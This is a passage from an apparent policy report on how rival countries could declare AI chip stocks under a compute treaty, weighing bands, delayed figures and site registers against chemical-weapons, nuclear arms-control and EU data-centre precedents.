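A factory could raise its output from 11,000 to 99,000 tonnes without changing its declaration. But the bands hide only the quantity. The state still has to identify the site, the plants on it that make the chemical, and what the chemical is for.

Each state also declares national totals, which are much more exact. For every Schedule 3 chemical, it gives the amounts the country produced, imported and exported, rounded to three significant figures, which changes a total by at most 0.5%. It breaks down imports and exports by trading partner, but can enter a small amount as "less than 30 tonnes".

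Under the convention, countries therefore declare a band for each factory and an exact national total. This presumably suits chemical companies, which don't want competitors to know their output. But if only one factory in a country makes a chemical, the national total is that factory's output, so anyone who sees the total knows the figure the band was meant to hide. If there are two, each owner can work out the other's output by subtracting its own from the total. A country where one company owned most of the AI chips would have the same problem.

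The exact figures for each site stay within the country. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) tell companies to report their actual tonnage to the national authority, and knowingly giving false information is an offence. According to the notes, a site must be declared at 30 tonnes, but OPCW inspectors may visit only if it makes more than 200 tonnes, the top of the lowest band. A site with a single Schedule 3 chemical therefore becomes open to inspection when it moves above the lowest band.

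The national total covers some of what the site threshold leaves out. If three British sites each make 25 tonnes of the same chemical, none of them appears as a declared site. But the UK government collects figures from every producer, importer and exporter, whatever the volume, so the 75 tonnes can still count towards the total. Reporting for the total doesn't by itself make a company subject to inspection. Other countries may count small producers differently, because the members have agreed on guidelines for adding up imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals but not production.

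### When two countries declare the same trade

The OPCW can check declarations of international trade without visiting a site. The exporting and importing governments each declare how much of a chemical was traded between their countries that year, and the two figures should match.

The two governments involved in a chemical transfer usually declare different figures for it. In its report on 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers above the declaration thresholds for 2023, of which 567 (70%), involving 89 states, showed discrepancies. The year before, OPCW (2024) had found discrepancies in 592 of 835 transfers (71%). These discrepancies were too large to be rounding errors, since the OPCW writes to the two governments only when their figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical.

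Most of the causes listed in the handbook are mundane. Some governments lack the laws to collect the data, and some traders don't know that they have to report. Officials confuse chemicals with similar names, such as dimethyl phosphite and diethyl phosphite. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in different years' totals. Countries have also disagreed about what an import is. So in 2008 the members adopted voluntary guidelines that count physical movements and exclude goods in transit, but most transfers still didn't match fifteen years later.

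Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals, has a far better record. Governments notify the OPCW of each transfer individually, and for 2023 both governments had notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers. So few shipments are easy to track, and trade in AI chips would involve far more, but a treaty could require both governments to report each large delivery instead of relying on a comparison of yearly totals afterwards.

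In the Vienna troop talks, one disagreement over numbers helped block a treaty for years. The OPCW can tolerate hundreds of disagreements over trade figures every year, partly because nobody has to destroy anything because of a trade figure. But when most pairs of figures disagree for innocent reasons, another disagreement is very weak evidence of cheating.

Declaring trade in bands would hide many of these mismatches without improving the data. If one country reported exports of 40 tonnes and its partner reported imports of 150, both would tick the 30–200 tonne band. If they reported 195 and 205 tonnes, they would tick different bands, though the figures are only 5% apart and the OPCW wouldn't currently count them as a discrepancy. A compute treaty that relied on comparing chip sales with chip purchases would need exact trade figures, even if it allowed bands for stocks. Country B might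 refuse, because exact import figures would reveal much of its growth.

### Bands for Countries A and B

A treaty could copy the convention's arrangement, with an exact national total and a band for each site. Suppose 20 of Country B's 50 sites hold 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents, 26 hold 30,000 to 100,000, and 4 hold 100,000 to 300,000. Adding up the lower and upper limits of these bands gives a national stock between 1.38 million and 4.4 million. B's declared total of 2 million fits, but so would 3 million, so the site bands could expose only a very large error in the total. But they would partly hide the size of B's largest cluster. With the assumptions used earlier, B's rival would know only that B's biggest 90-day training run at one site was between 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

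The more cautious option is to put the national total itself in a band. How much this hides depends on the width of the bands. Country A has 8 million H100-equivalents and Country B has 2 million, so the true ratio is 4:

| Bands, in millions | A declares | B declares | Possible values of A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 0.1 to 10 |
| 1–3, 3–10 | 3–10 | 1–3 | 1 to 10 |
| 1.5–3, 3–6, 6–12 | 6–12 | 1.5–3 | 2 to 8 |
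| 1–1.5, 1.5–2.25 and so on, up to 7.6–11.4 | 7.6–11.4 | 1.5–2.25 | 3.4 to 7.6 |

With one band, the declarations don't show which country is ahead. With two, they show that A has at least as much computing power as the other country, and it could have ten times as much. In general, if the top of every band is *r* times its bottom and the countries are *n* bands apart, the ratio between their stocks lies between *r*^(*n* − 1) and *r*^(*n* + 1), so two countries in neighbouring bands could always be level.

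If each doubling of compute adds 0.25 to capability, as assumed earlier, a ratio between 1 and 10 means a capability gap between 0 and 0.83. In a decisive race, the risk of disaster varies greatly over that range, so governments relying on the two-band declaration couldn't tell how dangerous their race was.

Rivals would also have other information. If Country A already estimates B's stock at 1.8 to 2.2 million, a declared band of 1 to 3 million adds nothing. If A's estimate runs from 0.7 to 3.3 million, the band narrows it only slightly. A band informs a rival only if it rules out something the rival still thought possible. To protect a secret, the band must cover a range that the rival's own estimate doesn't already narrow much, so that estimate has to be wider than the band, or nearly as wide. A band may do little of either when a leading power has good satellites and a lagging power has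 large, conspicuous sites.

Even an uninformative band has some diplomatic use. Country B can make a formal statement that A could later show to be false, without announcing publicly that B is four times smaller than A. And if a treaty limited B to 3 million, a declaration of "between 1 and 3 million" would give A exactly the information it needed.

### What happens at the edges

A country near any fixed boundary has a reason to adjust its behaviour. Suppose Country B's stock has grown to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. By adding just over 100,000 more, about half the capacity of its largest site today, it could declare the same band as Country A, 3 to 10 million. A lagging power that wanted to seem stronger might think the addition worthwhile.

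If the higher band brought inspections, B would have the opposite incentive. It could leave new chips abroad until after the counting date, or rent foreign computing power for a while instead of buying more. The Chemical Weapons Convention creates the same incentive at 200 tonnes, because a factory that produces slightly less is exempt from inspection.

A designer can reduce the problem by placing the inspection threshold in the middle of a band, so that crossing an edge changes only the declaration. The parties could also choose the counting date at random and announce it only after it has passed. Owners would then have to keep the chips away all year, which costs much more than keeping them away for a day.

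A country also reveals more about its stock when it crosses into a new band than while it stays inside one. While Country B declares 1 to 3 million, its rival knows its stock only to within a factor of three. When B moves to the next band, the rival learns that B has about 3 million. The convention's notice rules would make that estimate especially precise. A state must report a planned upward change in a site's Schedule 3 band at least five days before the change begins. If B had to give the same notice and its stock doubled every year, the stock would grow by only about 1% between the notice and the crossing.

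Bands delay the disclosure of a country's growth rate only until it has crossed two band boundaries. If B passed 3 million in one month and 10 million 21 months later, A could calculate that B's stock had doubled every year on average.

Britain's nuclear arsenal shows how visible crossing a band's limit can be. In 2010 the British government said its stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads, in effect a band from zero to 225. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. Other governments and campaigners criticised the increase, although the announcement didn't give the actual size of the stockpile. The ceiling made the policy clear, and the government couldn't quietly plan to exceed it without breaking its word.

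States could avoid fixed edges by each placing their own band around the true figure. Country B could declare 1.2 to 3.6 million, choosing the position at random so that the middle of the range didn't reveal the true figure. But if it chose again the next quarter, with an unchanged stock, it might declare 0.9 to 2.7 million. Country A could then combine the two declarations to conclude that B had between 1.2 and 2.7 million, and each new declaration could narrow the range further. B could prevent this by keeping the same band until its stock outgrew it, but the band would then have fixed edges again.

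### Bands that growth makes obsolete

The chemical bands can stay the same for years because a country's chemical output seldom doubles within a year, but compute can grow faster. If both countries doubled their stocks every year, A would pass 10 million in about four months and B would pass 3 million in about seven. After 28 months B would pass 10 million too. If the top band were "above 10 million", both countries would declare that band from then on, however far apart their stocks were.

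China's official total grew even faster, rising by 177% in the year to June 2026. At that rate, a country would cross a threefold band in about 13 months, and a treaty that took two years to negotiate could have obsolete bands by the time it entered into force.

The parties could meet every year to set new bands, but each would know its own stock and argue for the edges that suited it. Its arguments might also reveal something about that stock to the other side, for example if Country B fought hard for an edge at 2.5 million instead of 1.8 million.

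An automatic rule avoids the yearly argument. Every edge could double each year, for example, turning the bands of 1 to 3 and 3 to 10 million into 2 to 6 and 6 to 20 million. A country whose stock doubled every year would never change bands. But if B's stock grew by only 50% a year, it would be 6.75 million after three years, when the bottom of its band had risen to 8 million. B would drop into the band below, and its declaration would in effect show that it was falling behind. For a government that chose bands to hide its weakness, this could be worse than publishing a rising total. Bands tied to the world's total stock of AI chips would have the same effect, and would also need a reliable estimate of that stock.

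Wider bands need redrawing less often, but they also hide more. If a band's upper limit were 100 times its lower limit, a country that entered at the bottom and doubled its capacity every year would stay in it for more than six years. Almost every serious competitor would also fall in the same band.

### What an old figure shows

Delay leaves the figure exact and makes it out of date instead. If a stock doubles at a steady rate, the age of the figure determines how much of the present stock it shows:

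declared figure = present stock × 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

If a country's computing stock doubles every year, a figure declared one year late is half the current one. Country A, with 8 million H100-equivalents today, would declare 4 million, and Country B, with 2 million, would declare 1 million. A's declared figure is still four times B's. As long as both stocks grow at the same rate, a delay hides their current size but not which country is ahead or by what factor.

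If they don't, the ratio is wrong too:

apparent lead = true lead × 2^(delay ÷ B's doubling time − delay ÷ A's doubling time)

| Growth over the past year | A's year-old figure | B's year-old figure | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every year | 4 million | 1 million | 4 to 1 |
| A doubles every six months, B every year | 2 million | 1 million | 2 to 1 |
| A doubles every year, B every six months | 4 million | 500,000 | 8 to 1 |

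The true lead today is 4 to 1 in every row. Delayed figures always understate the position of whichever country is growing faster. In the middle row, A's lead has doubled in a year, and B doesn't know it. If the delay were two years instead of one, both countries would declare 500,000 and appear level. In the last row, A thinks it is twice as far ahead as it is, the kind of overconfidence that raised the risk in the racing models.

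A competent rival would use old figures to estimate current ones. Suppose Country B's last three yearly declarations, each a year old when it appeared, were 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Country A would extend the series and guess that B has 2 million now. If B has kept doubling each year, that is correct. So delay gives little secrecy to a country that grows steadily, and mainly hides changes of pace. If B had instead doubled twice in the past year, it would have 4 million, and A's guess would be half the true figure.

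Each side would want to know about exactly this kind of change in the other. If B got a large number of chips from smugglers or a new factory this spring, a one-year delay would let B install and use them before A learned of them and could tighten its export controls. A might therefore regard a year-old figure as nearly worthless for enforcement.

Reporting intervals add to the delay. If each country publishes a year-old figure once a year, the figure is 12 months old when it appears and almost 24 months old just before it is replaced. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 90 days after the end of the year to declare what they produced, so even figures declared on time are 15 months old when the next ones are due. The OPCW reported that only 76 of the 102 states that submitted these declarations in 2024 met the deadline. The public waits even longer, as the OPCW's count of mismatches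 in 2023 trade appeared in a document dated November 2025.

### How late is too late?

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the question of how old information can be and still be useful. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It then sets a "timeliness goal", the period within which its inspectors should detect that enough material for one bomb is missing:

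| Material | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | about 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals follow the conversion times only roughly. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, well under the one-month goal. Even so, the principle is useful for compute. The acceptable delay depends on how quickly the other side could do something dangerous with what it has hidden.

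For compute, a comparable conversion would start with a delivery of chips above an agreed limit and end with a finished model. Installation can be quick. In 2024 the company xAI set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus 1 data centre in about four months. If a 90-day training run followed, the whole process would take seven months. A cheat could begin the day after a counting date, so in the worst case its rival would wait for the next count and then for the delay:

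| Counting interval | Delay before release | Longest wait | Compared with seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months to spare |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1 month to spare |
| 12 months | none | 12 months | 5 months too late |
| 12 months | 3 months, as for chemicals | 15 months | 8 months too late |
| 3 months | 12 months | 15 months | 8 months too late |

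Yearly declarations would be too slow even with no delay. The time to spare also has to cover checking the figure, complaining and deciding on a response, so one month is probably too little. This calculation generously assumes that the cheat declares its chips truthfully, and if it lies, even a punctual declaration doesn't help.

A state that already owned enough chips could move much faster. Country B's largest site, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Even an up-to-date declaration of stocks would not reveal the run, because the stock wouldn't change. The delays discussed here therefore matter only for limits on how much compute a country has.

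Unlike the physics of plutonium, AI algorithms improve from year to year. If the computation needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, the 90-day run would take 30 days a year later, and the whole process would take five months instead of seven. The second row of the table would then be too slow. A treaty would have to shorten its delays about as often as it redrew its bands.

Longer delays do less harm when the rival has another source of warning. Satellites can detect a very large data centre under construction long before its chips arrive, so a delayed figure for such a site might be tolerable. The same delay would be more worrying for chips spread over many ordinary buildings.

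### Plans in bands, results in exact figures

The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses the problem of timing by requiring states to declare expected as well as past activity. At least 60 days before each year begins, a state declares the sites it expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, and the production band for each. As the OPCW's handbook explains, the state must then report any planned increase to a higher band before it happens. The state declares its national totals, to three figures, within 90 days of the end of the year.

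Compute declarations could work the same way. In November, Country B would declare that it expected to have between 1 and 3 million H100-equivalents throughout the coming year. It would have to announce any move to a higher band in advance, and would release the exact figures later, perhaps after another year. Country A would get early warning of a large build-up without learning B's exact stock at the time, and could later see from the exact figures whether B had stayed within its band.

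Advance notice would have to be much longer than the five days the convention requires, since a country can't react to 100,000 new chips in under a week. According to the handbook, states often report changes of plan late, or the OPCW discovers them only from the next year's declaration or during an inspection. A country that intended to cheat wouldn't announce its plans, but it would break a clear rule as soon as it crossed the edge of its band. B could also alter the old figures before releasing them, unless it had sealed them in advance with a cryptographic code.

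### Nuclear stockpiles, published late

The United States has several times been willing to publish nuclear stockpile figures after a delay. In the 1990s it declassified the yearly totals for 1945 to 1961. In May 2010 the Defense Department published the totals from 1962 to September 2009, when the stockpile held 5,113 warheads. The newest figure in that release was about seven months old, and the oldest was nearly half a century old.

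After that, the delay depended on who was in power. The first Trump administration published the 2017 total, 3,822 warheads, after about six months, but then stopped. The Biden administration released the missing figures in October 2021, when the 2018 figure was three years old. It then published no new totals until July 2024, when it released those for 2021 to 2023. No treaty set a schedule, so each administration could decide whether a release suited it.

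These gaps did little harm to estimates, because the stockpile hardly changed. In September 2023 it stood at 3,748 warheads, only 2% below the 2017 figure. But if a stock of AI chips doubled every year, a six-year-old figure would be less than 2% of the current total.

The 1950s are a closer parallel. The American stockpile grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 18,638 in 1960, doubling about every 20 months. Even a one-year delay in publishing the figures would have hidden about a third of the stockpile. Yet the US government waited more than thirty years to release the totals. It became open about its numbers once they were stable or falling and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

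Declarations of civil plutonium combine delay with rounding. Under guidelines adopted in 1997, nine countries agreed to publish their civil plutonium stocks each year through the IAEA, giving the amount held on 31 December, generally rounded to the nearest 100 kilograms. China took part for years, while it had very little civil plutonium. It stopped after declaring its stock for the end of 2016. At the time, it was planning reactors and reprocessing plants that would make the figure much larger and of more interest to its rivals. Because the guidelines were voluntary, the other countries could only ask it to resume.

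## Giving a full site list to a limited audience

Under the plutonium guidelines, nine countries agreed to publish rounded totals. It took the United States and the Soviet Union about twenty years to agree to tell each other how many missiles were at each base, and in later treaties they kept much of that detail from the public.

### From American estimates to Soviet addresses

The first agreement, SALT I, included no Soviet declaration of land-based missiles. In 1972 both governments froze their launchers for these missiles at the number already built or under construction. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the American total as 1,054 and the Soviet total as "an estimated 1,618". The agreement did include Soviet numbers for submarine launchers, a base level of 740 and a ceiling of 950, because the Soviet Union could add launchers at sea only by scrapping older ones.

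A freeze on construction hardly needs a declared total. Under SALT I, each side only had to check that the other wasn't digging new silos, which satellites could see. Countries A and B could similarly agree to build no more very large data centres, and neither would have to declare any chips. But SALT I allowed both sides to put better missiles in their existing silos, and the United States was already fitting its missiles with several warheads each. Countries could likewise put better chips in their existing data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If Country B replaced all its chips over three years without using any more power, its 2 million H100-equivalents would become about 8 million, as much as Country A has today.

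Soviet military secrecy extended to the country's own diplomats. In a transcript published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, a speaker from the Soviet side recalls that even top ambassadors did not know the country's military doctrine, and admits having known little about how powerful the missiles were.

SALT II, signed in 1979, was the first of these agreements to include agreed figures for both sides. The memorandum reproduced by FAS (1979) gives figures in ten categories but no locations. As of 1 November 1978, the United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based missiles, 656 for submarine missiles and 574 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly said that handing over the numbers had repealed four hundred years of Russian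 history.

By then the Soviet Union had less reason to be embarrassed. Its total was 2,504 to the Americans' 2,284, and American satellites had already counted most of it. The treaty's later ceiling of 2,250 would still have required Moscow to give up 254 launchers or bombers. But unlike in the Vienna troop talks, the two sides could agree on what they were counting before they argued about cuts. According to FAS, the United States neither required nor relied on the data for verification. The data was meant to ensure that both sides applied the treaty's definitions in the same way.

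The categories also revealed a change that a total would have hidden. When each side declared its numbers again at the treaty's signing in June 1979, the Soviet Union still had 1,398 launchers for land-based missiles, but the number for missiles with multiple warheads had risen from 576 to 608. Similarly, subtotals by chip type would show an upgrade in Country B's data centres that a count of the data centres would miss.

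The two governments planned to update the figures at every session of their joint commission. The Senate never ratified the treaty, so the regular updates never properly started.

Arms control declarations began to include locations with the INF Treaty in 1987. Each side listed the missiles and launchers at every base, storage site and repair facility, with geographic coordinates. The Soviet list included 650 SS-20 missiles, 405 of them deployed. The parties updated the data every six months, and inspectors visited the listed sites to check the initial data. As Fetter explains in *Stockpile declarations*, a treaty that limits or bans weapons needs an initial declaration of their number and location as a baseline for the reductions.

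The change of policy under Gorbachev made this much openness possible, and the treaty's purpose helped. The two sides had to destroy all the missiles within three years, so a list of their locations would soon be of little use to an attacker. The governments even published the original list, with coordinates, alongside the treaty.

Under START I, signed in 1991, both sides kept thousands of warheads and were more careful about who saw what. The treaty's database gave the number of missiles at each base, and the parties again updated it every six months. They put the exact coordinates and site diagrams in a separate agreement, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes as classified. By then the two militaries had been hosting each other's inspectors for three years.

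The United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles and bombers every six months under START I for fifteen years, until the treaty expired in December 2009. New START resumed the exchange when it came into force in 2011. It also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, so that each side could follow individual weapons from one base to another.

| Agreement | What it recorded | Who received the details | Updates |
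|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | American totals, and Soviet numbers only for submarine launchers | Everyone | None |
| SALT II (1979) | Totals in ten categories | Everyone | Planned for each commission session |
| INF (1987) | Missiles and launchers at each site, with coordinates | The partner, and at first everyone | Every six months |
| START I (1991) | Missiles at each base, with coordinates listed separately | The partner, and the public in part | Every six months |
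| New START (2010) | Forces at each base, with an identifier for each missile and bomber | The partner | Every six months |

START I is a closer precedent for AI than the INF Treaty, because the owners of AI chips would keep using them after the declaration. A list of Country B's data centres would stay sensitive for as long as the data centres were running.

### What a limited audience could not achieve

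Keeping declarations from the public wasn't always enough to make them acceptable. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their total stocks of nuclear warheads and of the materials for making them. The American draft of June 1995 would have kept the data confidential and covered current stocks, the number of weapons dismantled each year since 1980, and the material produced each year since 1970. According to Fetter, Russia declined to discuss the draft. The American chair of the working group had the impression that its scope went well beyond what some of the Russians would consider.

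Russia was meanwhile giving the same partner a list of its missile bases. One likely reason for the difference is that launchers, as Fetter points out, are much easier to count and much harder to hide than warheads. The Americans already knew a lot about the launchers, so a Russian list gave away less. The draft also asked for decades of production history, which would have shown how Russia built its arsenal as well as its size.

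If that explanation is right, large data centres resemble launchers and the chips inside them resemble warheads. Country B might give Country A the addresses of its 50 sites fairly readily but refuse to say what is in them. It might also agree to provide a current list but refuse to disclose each site's purchases since 2020, because those records would expose its suppliers.

### Two tiers of access

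New START set different rules for what the two governments told each other and what they could tell the public. *The Importance of Nuclear Transparency* (Reif and Estanislau, 2011) explains that the half-yearly exchanges were classified, but that either government could publish the overall totals for both sides. Each could also publish details about its own forces, but needed the other's agreement to release details about the other's forces.

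At first it was unclear whether even the totals would be made public. When the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen asked the Obama administration what it would release, it said it would release nothing for at least six months, and perhaps nothing at all. But it published the first totals in June 2011, less than four months after the treaty entered into force. The United States had 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,537.

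The public still received less than under START I, when the two countries published totals twice a year and the United States released the more detailed database on request. Kristensen said this had let outside observers monitor whether both countries were complying. Under New START, outsiders mostly had to trust what the governments said about compliance. For AI, those outsiders would include both countries' allies, independent researchers and most of the two countries' legislators. Reif and Estanislau objected to the secrecy but accepted that some facts, such as the exact locations of missile silos, should stay classified.

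Countries A and B could copy this arrangement. Each would give the other its full site list, and the public would learn only the two national totals. This might work well for Country A. It would protect Country B from terrorists and third countries but not from Country A, and everyone would still learn that Country B had only a quarter of Country A's computing power.

New START's public totals embarrassed neither side because both had the same limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and were close to it. Two countries with very unequal computing power could tell the public less. Each would give its partner the site list but publish only a capacity band, or a joint statement that both were within their limits. Even a band too wide to be useful to a rival may be adequate for the press.

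The list also made New START's inspections manageable. Each side could carry out up to 18 a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts didn't know which one the inspectors would pick, so they had a reason to be truthful about all of them. If inspectors had been given only a national total, they would have had no claim to test at any particular base.

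### How the exchange ended

In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Inspections had already stopped, first because of the Covid pandemic and then because Russia refused to resume them. Russia did not send the data due that March. The United States responded by withholding its own detailed data, and in June it stopped notifying Russia about the status and location of its missiles. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but it no longer provided the information needed to check this.

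Public disclosure lasted slightly longer than the private exchange. In May 2023 the United States published its own totals for March, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and called on Russia to do the same, but Russia didn't. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) calls the treaty a "hollow shell" after the suspension. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two countries had not made a full exchange for more than three years.

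Each side kept the lists it already had, and these were still useful because missile silos don't move. An old list of AI sites would lose its value much faster. If a country's stock of chips doubled every year, a list as old as the last New START exchange was in February 2026 would show only about 9% of the country's chips. A government that left an AI agreement would therefore soon regain most of its secrecy, although the addresses of its older sites would remain known. This might make governments more willing to accept a full list at the start, but their partners couldn't rely on old data for long after a breakdown.

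Albertson argues that the next treaty between the United States and Russia should be mainly about data exchanges, notifications and inspections. It could omit central limits or set them safely above New START's, since the United States wants freedom to respond to China's build-up. The two sides would declare their total nuclear arsenals, and inspectors could check the figures at warhead storage sites. By Albertson's reasoning, Countries A and B could exchange site lists years before they were ready to limit anything. However, Russia rejected a less ambitious exchange of warhead data in 1995.

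Albertson also proposes that Britain, France and the United States offer Russia and China a simpler agreement, with some information on nuclear holdings and limited access. An AI agreement that started with two countries and later admitted twenty might face the same choice between wider membership and more detail, unless only the original two exchanged full lists.

### What the AI proposals ask for

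Most plans for an AI treaty choose the most detailed option. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, and seven include a registry of where chips are. One reason is that nobody outside the owners and governments knows where most of the chips are. They cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites, so a determined search would find more.

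The most fully worked-out text is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Its rules on declaration are strict:

- A country must declare every set of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.
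- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, it must hand over a register with the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available.
- It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- It must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within the country, and wait for approval.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 based on the training runs they want to control. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. Few private individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would not affect hobbyists.

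The threshold is far lower than any discussed so far. Suppose that, besides its 50 large sites, Country B had another 20,000 H100-equivalents in university departments and company offices, in clusters of 40. These would add only 1% to its stock but 500 entries to its list. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and admit that clusters of fewer than 100, like these, would be hard to find. As one alternative, they suggest starting with sites above 100,000 chips in the first ten days and moving on to those above 10,000 over the next thirty.

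Even a threshold of 16 chips might not stay low enough. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, the equivalent threshold would be about 5 chips after one year and fewer than 2 after two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still uses the threshold of 16.

Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips instead of buildings because small sites are hard to pick out. A data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote in 2024, about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, so a site that size could be hidden in many places.

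They also argue that a list of data centres would cover too much. More than 80% of the electricity used by data centres at the time went to work other than AI. If a treaty required a list of every data centre above 5 megawatts, it would include some that run classified government networks and have no AI chips. Suppose Country B had 300 data centres of that size, 50 of them with AI chips. A chip registry would reveal far more than the site list about those 50, but nothing about the other 250. A government worried mainly about its military networks might therefore prefer the registry, even though it is more detailed. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centre construction.

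### Who would read the register

*Article V Chip Consolidation* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an earlier version of the MIRI draft, had a new international agency oversee the chips. In the later version by Scher and colleagues, a technical body receives the registers but must pass everything, including inspection results, to the United States and China unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on checking each other with their own analysts.

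The international body would therefore not keep American and Chinese declarations from the other country. If China declared a cluster to it, Washington would receive the serial numbers. Other countries would give their registers to both powers, but the draft doesn't give them the same right to see the American and Chinese ones. Military and intelligence sites would still have to be in the register, but the draft lets the technical body use less intrusive checks there. These might rely more on automatic monitoring and less on foreign visitors.

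The draft also makes the fear of attack harder to dismiss. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared facilities partly because they would be easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable there. Another article of the draft allows members to sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. The site list is openly meant to serve as a target list in that case. Country B would have to trust Country A never to use the list on the basis of a false accusation. The draft has the United States and China review such actions only after they have been taken.

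Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet and propose building up to it through smaller transparency measures. A two-tier exchange limited to the largest sites would be a plausible first step.

### Europe's register of data centres

The European Union already runs a two-tier register of data centres, for environmental reasons. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires the owner or operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on it every year. The reports, which go into a European database, include the site's location, floor area, power capacity, and energy and water use. The European Commission and national authorities can see the figures for each site, while the public sees totals for each country and for the whole EU. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

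Koopmanschap and Barten use a rule of thumb that 10 megawatts supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the 500-kilowatt threshold corresponds to about 500 H100-equivalents. That is about thirty times MIRI's threshold but far below the size that satellites can reliably identify. Civilian authorities can evidently collect data on quite small sites without sending inspectors to find them. But they don't collect the number or type of AI chips, so the register would need extra questions to serve as a compute declaration.

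The directive required operators to publish their information, except where the law protects trade secrets and confidentiality. The Commission's detailed rules of 2024 then classed all information on individual data centres as commercially confidential. Critics object that this made a blanket rule of what should have been an exception, and that people living near a data centre have a right to know how much water and power it uses. Operators reply that these figures would help competitors work out their capacity and costs. Germany's own 2023 law, by contrast, required operators to publish various figures for each site.

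Compliance has also been weak. The Commission estimates that fewer than half of the data centres that should have reported in the first round did so. Some operators may not have known about the new duty, and it is hard to tell from the totals which sites are missing.

The register is a useful model for how a government could gather a site list at home, but much weaker evidence that a country would give such a list to a rival. European companies report to authorities that already regulate them and have no interest in sabotaging them, yet many operators still want the data kept secret.

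### Do international inspectorates leak?

The most common objection to giving a site list to an international body is that the data will get out. The risk depends partly on how many people are supposed to have the data in the first place:

| Arrangement | Who is entitled to site data |
|---|---|
| New START | The treaty partner |
| IAEA | Agency staff who need it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspectorate and, for many declarations, the other member states |
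| MIRI draft | The technical body, the United States and China |
| EU register | The Commission and national authorities |

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many governments can see the list. If each had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 4% with two governments, 33% with twenty, and 98% with all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

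The worst known case involved the UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. American intelligence placed its own people among the inspectors and hid listening equipment in the UN's remote monitoring system, according to press reports in 1999. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Some analysts concluded from the choice of targets, which included buildings used by Saddam Hussein's security services, that the planners had used what the inspectors had learned. If they were right, this is what a government declaring its data centres would fear. But the inspectors in Iraq depended heavily on American intelligence and equipment, and Iraq had accepted them only after losing a war. Country B could refuse an inspectorate that depended so heavily on Country A.

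The IAEA has a better record of keeping the data that states declare confidential. Its standard agreement requires it to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and Scher and colleagues note that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. But its confidential reports on Iran, which include figures such as the size of the country's stock of enriched uranium, often reach journalists within hours of being sent to member governments. Most of these leaks probably come from those governments, which suggests that an AI inspectorate should tell its members only whether a country has complied.

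Hackers have also broken into the IAEA's computers. In November 2012 a group published the contact details of more than a hundred nuclear experts, taken from an old server. The agency said no confidential inspection data had been stolen. Iran has repeatedly accused it of passing on information that helped Israel kill Iranian scientists, but nobody has publicly proved this. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the agency had been inspecting. Both countries' intelligence services had known about the main sites for years, so the attacks don't show that inspectors gave away the locations. Even so, a government deciding whether to declare its data centres would notice that inspections hadn't protected those sites.

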